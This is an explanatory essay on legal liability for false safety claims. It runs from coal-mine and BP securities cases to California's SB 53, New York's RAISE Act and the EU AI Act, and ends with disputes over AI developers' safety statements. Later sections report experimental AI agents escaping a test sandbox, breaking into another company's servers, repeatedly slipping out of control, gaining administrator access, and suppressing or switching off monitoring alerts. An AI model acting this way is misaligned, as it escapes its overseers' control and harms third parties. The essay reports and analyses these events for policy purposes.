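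### What a shareholder has to prove

Investors are better placed than most households to use what a firm discloses. Analysts read company filings for a living, and a shareholder who dislikes what they find can sell within seconds. Investors who bought shares because of a false statement can also sue. To win a private fraud case under Rule 10b-5, an investor must prove six things, which Judge Berger (2012), in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, listed:

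- The company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, or left one out where it had a duty to include it.
- It meant to deceive investors, or was severely reckless about misleading them.
- The falsehood was connected to someone's buying or selling shares.
- The investor relied on it.
- The investor lost money.
- The falsehood caused the loss.

Investors can often establish reliance on a company's statement without having read it. If the company's shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that the share price reflects the company's public statements, so anyone who paid that price relied on them indirectly.

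Investors have more difficulty proving that a lie caused their loss when there has been an accident. Suppose a mining company's shares fall from $50 to $40 after an explosion, $7 because it has lost a profitable mine and $3 because investors discover that managers lied about safety. The company will argue that the lie did not cause the $7 drop. To recover any of that $7, investors would have to show that the lie concealed the danger that led to the explosion.

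A 1995 federal law also makes these cases hard to start. Investors must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading and give specific facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness. They must usually do this before they can demand the company's internal documents, so they rely heavily on former employees, government investigations and the company's own admissions.

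### Massey's injury rates

Massey Energy was the largest coal producer in central Appalachia. After a fire at one of its mines killed two workers in 2006, it agreed to a $4.2 million settlement that included guilty pleas to ten criminal charges. The company also had to report to shareholders every year on worker safety. It began telling investors that safety was "job one", that it led the industry in safety and that a safe mine was a profitable mine.

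On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey's shares fell 11.4 percent the next day. In September, the company admitted that it had understated its main safety figure for three years. That figure was the number of injuries that caused a worker to miss at least one normal workday, per 200,000 hours worked (roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year).

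| Year | Rate Massey reported | Corrected rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.05 | 2.63 | 28% |
| 2008 | 1.93 | 2.52 | 30% |
| 2009 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 40% |

Massey's injury rate did improve over the two years, but by 11 percent instead of 19. The company blamed the discrepancy on lapses in its reporting procedures. Miners told Congress that managers had discouraged them from filling in injury forms and had paid injured men to sit in the bathhouse. Investors alleged that the pay of two senior executives, including the chief executive, Don Blankenship, depended partly on the injury rate, and that guards warned miners when inspectors arrived.

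Massey asked Judge Berger to dismiss the investors' suit, arguing that its statements about safety were puffery and that anyone could look up its violations on the mine regulator's website. She refused in March 2012. She held that a claim to lead the industry in safety could be proved true or false, and Massey had told investors that safety was tied to its profits. She also found the company's statement that violations occurred "from time to time" inconsistent with its record, which included 61 withdrawal orders from the regulator at Upper Big Branch in 2009 alone. She left open whether investors could have learned the truth from the website, a question to be decided later in the case.

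Berger had to assume at this stage that the investors' allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Massey had committed fraud. The company's new owner later settled the case for $265 million. In 2015, a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of making false statements to investors and the SEC.

### When safety claims are puffery

Ten years after Berger's decision, Judge Castel dismissed most of a similar suit over a coal mine in Queensland, Australia (*In re Peabody Energy Corp. Securities Litigation*, 2022). Peabody had told investors that safety was its "first value" and that it maintained "constant vigilance". The mine, Peabody's most profitable, caught fire in September 2018 and stopped producing coal for well over a year. Castel held that these claims were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. He cited earlier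 rulings by the federal appeals court in New York that treated vague praise of a company's risk management as puffery.

Peabody had also made specific statements, including that safety at the mine had improved 80 percent since 2013. Castel dismissed the claims over those too, because the investors had not alleged that the figures were false and the company had warned them that fires and explosions were possible. But he let them pursue the company over two statements of 25 September, in which Peabody described high gas levels in the mine without mentioning the black smoke that people had seen coming from it three days earlier. Once the company chose to discuss conditions at the mine, it had to tell the whole truth about them.

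| | Massey | Peabody |
|---|---|---|
| General claim | Safety is "job one" | Safety is our "first value" |
| Specific claim | Injury rates that the company later corrected | Safety figures that nobody showed to be false |
| What it said about risk | Violations occur "from time to time" | Fires and explosions could occur |
| Result | The whole case went ahead | Only the claims about the undisclosed smoke went ahead |

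The slogans are nearly the same, so they probably do not explain the different results. Massey had admitted that its figures were wrong, and investors could compare its boasts with a long record of citations. The cases also fell under different appeals courts. A company looking for the safest course would conclude that it should praise its own safety culture, publish few numbers and warn of every possible disaster.

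Castel also dismissed claims about Peabody's optimistic schedule for reopening the mine. Federal law protects predictions if the company labels them as such and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. Investors therefore find it much harder to sue over a statement that a mine "will be safe by December" than over one that it is safe today.

### How much oil was leaking?

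The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, and oil began pouring from BP's well beneath it. In securities filings on 29 and 30 April, BP estimated the leak at "up to" 5,000 barrels a day. The SEC (2012) alleged that BP already had at least five calculations or sets of data that pointed to a much higher rate. Internal figures ran as high as 146,000 barrels a day. Robert Khuzami, the agency's enforcement director, said in *Remarks During News Conference About Enforcement Actions Against BP* (2012) that 5,000 was at or near the bottom of the ranges in BP's own analyses.

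In a third filing, on 4 May, BP attributed the 5,000 figure to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a government agency that had given that estimate. The SEC still considered the filing misleading because BP left out its own higher estimates, of which it had at least six by then. Executives kept defending the 5,000 figure in public and called much higher outside estimates scaremongering. In August, a group of government and academic experts put the flow at 52,700 to 62,200 barrels a day, but BP never corrected its filings.

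The flow rate mattered to investors because federal law allowed pollution fines of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or more for gross negligence. At the basic rate, each day of the spill could cost BP $5.5 million if its figure was right and between $58 million and $68 million if the experts' estimates were. BP could reasonably have said that the flow was hard to measure, and its highest internal figure turned out to be more than twice the official one, but an honest filing would have given the range of estimates.

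In November 2012, BP agreed to pay a $525 million penalty, then the third largest in the SEC's history and more than nine times what Vale later paid over its dam. BP also pleaded guilty in a criminal case that covered some of the same matters, according to NYU Law. The SEC planned to give the $525 million to investors who had lost money. Such a penalty partly moves money from the company's shareholders at the time of payment to those who bought at an inflated price. It deters managers only if the shareholders who bear the penalty hold them responsible.

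### Lost reputation

A firm caught lying may lose far more in market value than it pays in fines. Two studies that share an author, Jonathan Karpoff, reached very different conclusions about this depending on what the firm had done.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, measured how far share prices fell when news broke that a company had violated environmental law. They studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and had details of fines for 148, according to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The companies lost significant market value, but roughly as much as the legal penalties alone would explain. Investors evidently did not expect many customers or business partners to leave. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, also found no significant reputational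 penalty, on average, in more recent data.

The results were much worse for companies that misled investors. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 firms that faced federal enforcement action for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, these firms lost 38 percent of their market value when the news came out. A company worth $1 billion would have lost $380 million, made up of:

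- $93 million because investors now knew what its accounts should have said
- $33 million in expected fines and legal settlements
- $253 million in lost reputation, meaning that investors expected lower sales and higher costs for borrowing and contracts

The loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the other two parts from the total loss, so any error in those parts would affect the estimate. Their sample includes only firms that were caught, and all the cases involved financial records, not safety.

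Reputational losses probably differ between pollution and fraud because the victims differ. A bank that discovers a borrower's accounts are false can charge more interest, and a supplier can demand payment in advance. People who live downstream of a polluting factory may suffer more, but most of them do no business with the company and cannot penalize it with worse terms. In the 2008 study, the reputational loss was also larger for firms that relied more on trust in their business relationships.

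The people misled about safety are often like the factory's neighbours in that they cannot punish the firm by taking their business elsewhere. Gas customers, for example, cannot switch networks. A gas company's lenders could charge it more if they stopped believing its reports, but shareholders would lose less if the regulator let the company recover its borrowing costs from customers. Customers who have a choice do sometimes react. BP's fuel sales and profit margins fell in the weeks after the spill, though drivers were presumably reacting more to the spill itself than to BP's securities filings.

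Even a large reputational loss may not deter a false assurance that is unlikely to be discovered. In the earlier example, a company saved $100 million and faced a 20 percent chance of a $50 million fine in five years. If it also suffered a reputational loss of 7.5 times the fine, its total loss would be $425 million. The expected cost would rise from about $7 million to $58 million, which is still less than the $100 million it saved.

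### Does liability make firms say less?

Companies often object, plausibly, that the threat of lawsuits makes them disclose less. Suppose a gas company could add $1 million to its value by telling investors that it has tested 98 percent of its pipes. If there is a 5 percent chance that the figure is wrong and would lead to a $30 million lawsuit, publishing it costs $1.5 million on average, so the company does better to say something vague, such as that it takes testing seriously.

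Researchers have tested the objection mainly on financial disclosures, with conflicting results:

| Study | What changed | What firms did |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers and Van Buskirk | Investors sued the firm | Disclosed less afterwards |
| *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* | States made one type of shareholder suit harder to file | Disclosed more |
| Study of the Ninth Circuit | A court ruling made investor class actions harder to win | Issued fewer forecasts |
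| Robinson and colleagues | Investors sued a similar firm over its environmental disclosures | Talked more about the future and less about the past |

*Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that firms involved in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 gave investors less information after being sued. But firms that get sued are often in trouble and might have disclosed less anyway.

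Changes in the law provide a better test, because they also affect firms that have done nothing wrong. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* examined state laws that restricted derivative suits, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf, usually against its managers. After these laws took effect, firms issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results, which supports the objection. The evidence from the ruling in the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, weighs against it. After the ruling, firms there became about 6 percent less likely than firms elsewhere to issue any forecast in a given year, according to the American Accounting Association. Three years later they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 elsewhere.

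Both results can be right. In a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023), the threat of a lawsuit discourages managers from hiding bad news. But investors also pay more for a silent company's shares because they expect compensation if it hid something, and this makes silence less costly. When lawsuits become less likely, firms disclose less of their very bad news and more of their mildly bad news. Very bad news matters most for safety, so the model gives a reason to keep the threat of lawsuits.

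The environmental study is the closest to safety, and it suggests that liability changes what firms talk about. Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2023) found that after a lawsuit against a similar firm, companies said more about their environmental plans and less about their record. According to the researchers' summary on LexBlog, companies became more likely to publish emissions targets and less likely to publish past emissions. The researchers found no evidence that companies changed their environmental practices. One would expect the shift towards plans, given the legal protection for predictions that helped Peabody.

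Lawmakers can require firms to publish specific facts about the past, such as the percentage of pipes with a valid test record, so that firms can no longer avoid liability by offering a slogan or a target instead. Firms could still report the wrong number, as Massey did. It had to report to its shareholders on worker safety every year, and the injury rates it reported were too low for three years before an outside consultant identified the lapses.

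## Laws on AI developers' safety statements

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they assess and control the models' dangers. California and New York also ban misleading statements about the most serious risks. The fines in the state laws are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue, so older laws on deceptive business practices, public nuisance and securities may give developers a stronger reason to be honest than these fines do.

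### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

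The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things:

- how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- what safeguards it applies if they could
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it stops anyone from stealing or altering a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works
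- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally

The developer must then follow its framework. If it promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons and skips a test, it breaks the law even if the model is harmless. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of failing to follow its framework, which OpenAI disputes.

The act sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can make weak commitments that are easy to keep. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

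When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What counts as a false statement

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The word "misleading" covers half-truths, which the statute in Patrick Thompson's case does not cover.

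The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely calls a model safe without looking at the test results has acted in good faith, but probably not reasonably.

| Type of statement | Does SB 53 ban it? |
|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | Yes |
| True but misleading | Yes, unless the developer acted reasonably and in good faith |
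| Claim made without checking | Probably, because not checking is usually unreasonable |
| Honest error after a proper check | No |
| Too vague to test | Probably not, because it is unlikely to be material |

This exception makes the law more lenient than the nuclear rule in the VEPCO case, but it gives developers a good reason to check their claims. Legislators added it late. A California Assembly analysis lists it among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

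The ban is also limited to catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside this definition, even if the chatbot harmed many teenagers in separate incidents.

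The act's ban on false safety statements applies to smaller frontier developers, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. California would have to use another law to fine a smaller developer for the same lie.

### Incident reports and confidential summaries

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

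Developers must report only a few kinds of incident. Theft or alteration of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only incident that counts without harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report a model that escaped from a test, broke into another company's servers and damaged some files, if the model did not deceive the developer.

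Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Internal use matters because a company may be using a stronger model than any it sells.

The incident reports and these summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public does not see them. The office will publish only anonymised incident totals, starting in January 2027. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing a developer's private assessment with its advertising.

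*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a law under which the government trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, but checks their claims. The checking is the weaker part, because the act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer's files or repeat its tests, although the attorney general can subpoena documents under other laws. The report concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

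In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready. SB 53 still only requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, and does not require an audit.

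### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, and may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers cannot use contracts to forbid such reports.

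An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses. At Chubu, where senior managers dismissed two internal warnings, a rule like this might at least have put the warnings before the board.

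These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices that a published test result is wrong must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed protection for contractors from the bill, although a tip from a former General Electric inspector exposed TEPCO's falsified inspections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The act also offers whistleblowers no reward.

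### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53. The final version uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, requires a similar framework and bans the same kinds of misleading statement.

New York will learn of incidents sooner than California, however. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has happened, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will monitor compliance and can write detailed rules. These developers must send the office summaries of internal risks every three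 months unless it agrees to another schedule, whereas in California the developer chooses the schedule.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek court orders and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, PYMNTS reported. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The final act also leaves out the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

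Illinois went further on audits. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028 and to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. That rule would not have been enough in Gujarat, where auditors wanted a factory's business the following year whether or not they owned shares in it.

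### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers far more models than the state laws. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

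The European Commission can ask a provider for documents and information. If the provider intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. Separate consumer laws cover what a provider tells the public.

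The act gave the Commission enforcement powers over these models from 2 August 2026, so any record of how it uses them covers only four months. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
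| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No |

### Could Washington override the states?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT, a law firm, thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or persuade Congress to override it.

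Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026. In June, House members of both parties proposed a framework that would displace those laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the November elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. California's SB 53 gives way where federal law overrides it, and the state can let developers file incident reports under an equivalent federal rule instead.

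### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the company brings in enough revenue to cover SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation in just under eight minutes, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in about 23. If the chance of having to pay were one in five, the expected cost of a single California violation would be less than two minutes of revenue.

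A developer with four such quarters in a year would have $68 billion in revenue, and the EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter despite its revenue, but the American fines would barely affect the finances of a company this size.

SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation but doesn't define how to count violations, so the total penalty could exceed the cap. If a developer repeats a false claim in reports on ten models, the attorney general could argue for ten violations and $10 million. If each day that a false report stayed online counted separately, a year would cost up to $365 million. California's utilities commission counted by the day when it fined PG&E for its late correction, but it was applying a law written for utilities. A court applying SB 53 might well count one false report as one violation.

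### Deceptive business practices

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match the SB 53 maximum. A business practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

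This law applies to developers of any size and has no catastrophic risk threshold, so it can cover false claims about ordinary hacking or a chatbot's effect on children. Because it also bans "unlawful" practices, the attorney general could probably use it against a smaller developer that broke SB 53's ban on false statements. SB 53 expressly leaves existing remedies in place, as does the RAISE Act, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026).

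Small penalties per violation can add up to a large sum. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a similar one on advertising, for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each marketing communication as a violation and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation. The final total covered about 240,000 violations. The appeal court struck out a further $42 million for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the salespeople said.

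It is harder to predict how many violations a court would find in a misleading sentence on an AI developer's website. If the court counted its publication as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $2,500. If the company had also emailed the sentence to a million Californian subscribers and the court counted each email, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges must consider factors including the seriousness of the misconduct and the company's assets, and would be unlikely to impose anything near $2.5 billion for one sentence. Still, a developer cannot work out its possible penalty in advance as easily as it can under SB 53.

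The court can also order a company to change its practices. For example, it could bar a developer from claiming to monitor its tests until it does, or require independent checks. If an order stopped a company with Anthropic's revenue from selling anything for one day, the company would lose up to 185 times SB 53's maximum penalty.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, such as health or safety, that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Classic examples are a blocked road and a factory that pollutes the air. The usual remedy is abatement, a court order to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI lists public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law in its caption, but not SB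 53.

The state can prove a nuisance without a false statement, but what a company said can be central to the case. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund to find and remove lead hazards in older houses. They settled for $305 million in 2019, after almost 20 years of litigation.

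Other states have been less willing to extend public nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance did not cover the making and marketing of a legal product. An AI developer could make a similar argument, or say that it had already fixed the fault, so there was nothing left to abate. But an unsafe test that reaches strangers' computers looks more like a traditional nuisance than the sale of a drug does, because the people affected never chose to deal with the company.

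### When investors can compare the documents

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which exposes its safety claims to investors' lawsuits as well as regulators' fines. A company must file a registration statement before selling shares to the public, and investors can sue over a false statement in it without proving that the company knew it was false. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

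The possible damages for a false safety claim in a registration statement are much larger than the fines in SB 53. Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $80 and the price falls to $70 because such a claim proves false. Buyers who still hold the shares could claim up to $1 billion. The federal protection for predictions, which helped Peabody defend its schedule for reopening a mine, does not apply to initial public offerings.

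For later statements, investors generally have to prove intent or severe recklessness, and the new disclosure laws could help them do so. A listed developer reports to investors every quarter and may also be sending California a summary of the risks from its own use of its models. If the company describes a model getting around its monitoring in the summary but calls the monitoring effective in its quarterly report, investors have evidence of what it knew and when. The unredacted safety reports that SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years would be useful for the same reason, and five years is also the outer limit for bringing a federal securities fraud suit.

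Investors would have trouble getting these documents early enough to start a suit, because the summaries of internal risk are confidential and the developer keeps the unredacted reports to itself. A whistleblower or a government investigation would probably have to come first. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, which could include the securities regulator, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

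Developers may also respond by making the private document as bland as the public one. A lawyer who knows that investors may read a risk summary will want to remove its frankest sentences, so the Office of Emergency Services would learn less about the danger.

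## AI developers' statements compared with their internal evidence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each faced complaints that their public statements about safety did not match what they knew or had promised. In the most serious case, a suit of November 2026, California accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about how it tests its models. The other disputes concern a doubt that Anthropic left out of a public report, a promise that OpenAI reads more narrowly than its critics do, and a safety report that Google published late.

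| Dispute | Type | Established | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing | Alleged falsehood | AI agents escaped a test and broke into another company | What OpenAI had promised, and what its staff knew beforehand |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Omission | The private version was less sure than the public one | Whether Anthropic had already crossed a warning threshold |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Ambiguous promise | OpenAI rated the model a high cybersecurity risk | Whether that rating alone required extra safeguards |
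| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Broken commitment | The safety report came about three weeks after the model | Whether the commitment covered an "experimental" release |

### What OpenAI said about its tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the outside world, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

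Bonta says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to contain them. He alleges that OpenAI ran experiments without the safeguards used on its public models, broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its defences were too weak.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said it had since published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If other developers have the same problem, OpenAI may find it easier to argue that its testing was reasonable, but this doesn't answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own tests.

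Whether an assurance is false will depend largely on its exact wording. "We monitor our models" could be true of a company that checks only a tenth of its tests, but a single missed test would make "we monitor every test" false.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The breach alone does not prove that the assurances were false when OpenAI gave them, because a company can build and test a sandbox carefully and still be honestly mistaken about it. Bonta's case is stronger if OpenAI had warnings. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

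If staff saw that agents had escaped and OpenAI went on describing its tests as contained, that would be a knowing falsehood. If nobody noticed, OpenAI has a defence to that accusation, but its claim to monitor its models becomes harder to defend. The second case is consistent with OpenAI's account, as reported by Bonta, that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California can win in either case because its Unfair Competition Law does not require intent to deceive.

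Dates also matter, because an accurate statement can become misleading later. Suppose OpenAI posted an accurate description of its sandbox in March, the first agent escaped on 20 June, and the description was still online in July. The description would have become misleading on 20 June, much as TEPCO's 5.7-metre tsunami figure became misleading when the company did not update it.

According to Bonta, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says that OpenAI and others have found similar attacks since July, including on foreign government databases of health information, and that agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

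The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious each incident was and when the company found out. One failure in 12,500 tests, the rate if OpenAI ran a million, might be a respectable record for a sandbox, but it would still contradict a claim that the tests were isolated. If OpenAI found most of the incidents by searching old logs after July, they would reveal little about what its managers knew in June. They would still be damaging evidence about its monitoring, which should have caught them at the time.

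Boone reports that Bonta also relies on OpenAI's disclosures. In early October the company revealed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures support Bonta's view of the monitoring, but they also count in OpenAI's favour, because a company trying to hide the problem would probably not have published them. Both came after the July attack, so they don't prove what OpenAI knew when it gave assurances before the attack.

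It is less obvious whose decision the truth would have changed. No regulator was deciding whether to license OpenAI's tests, and Hugging Face could not have opted out of them. Business customers deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into their own systems are the most likely to have acted differently, because they would want to know how often the company had lost control of such agents. People using ChatGPT for recipes might not care, which could matter if a court asks whether the statements were likely to mislead ordinary consumers about anything important to them.

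### The dispute over documents

Bonta accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation that preceded his lawsuit. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

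A company may have good reasons to withhold some details, such as weaknesses that victims have not yet fixed. Those reasons would justify redacting parts of a list of incidents, but they are weaker grounds for withholding the whole list. A judge could settle much of this disagreement by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

The dispute also affects how much weight the complaint deserves. Bonta makes his allegations "on information and belief", which means he believes them but cannot yet vouch for them directly. If he is right about the subpoenas, he wrote the complaint without seeing most of OpenAI's internal evidence. The suit gives him another chance to get it, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

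A defendant in California usually has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer might not be due until mid-December or later.

### How many violations?

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law and that its testing is a public nuisance. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people and organisations lost, give up the profits from those practices and pay civil penalties. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users.

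The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible. Bonta named two, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group, and left room to add others. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Most that one defendant could pay | Both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misleading assurance on a website | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
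| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each day that an assurance stayed online for a year | 365 | $912,500 | $1.8 million |
| Each Californian customer who received it, if there were 3 million | 3,000,000 | $7.5 billion | $15 billion |

Counting violations by incident fits a deception claim poorly, because an agent's escape does not mislead a customer. It might work better if the state argued that running unsafe tests was itself an unfair practice. Counting by customer suits a deception claim better and is closer to how a court counted marketing messages in the pelvic mesh case against Johnson & Johnson, but the state would have to show that the assurances reached those customers.

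### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report differed from the version it shared with an outside reviewer on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because a developer that uses its models to help build new ones may produce each generation before anyone has properly assessed the last.

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the version in force since July has two conditions:

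- Anthropic observes or expects its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI doing the research, and not just more computing power or other resources.

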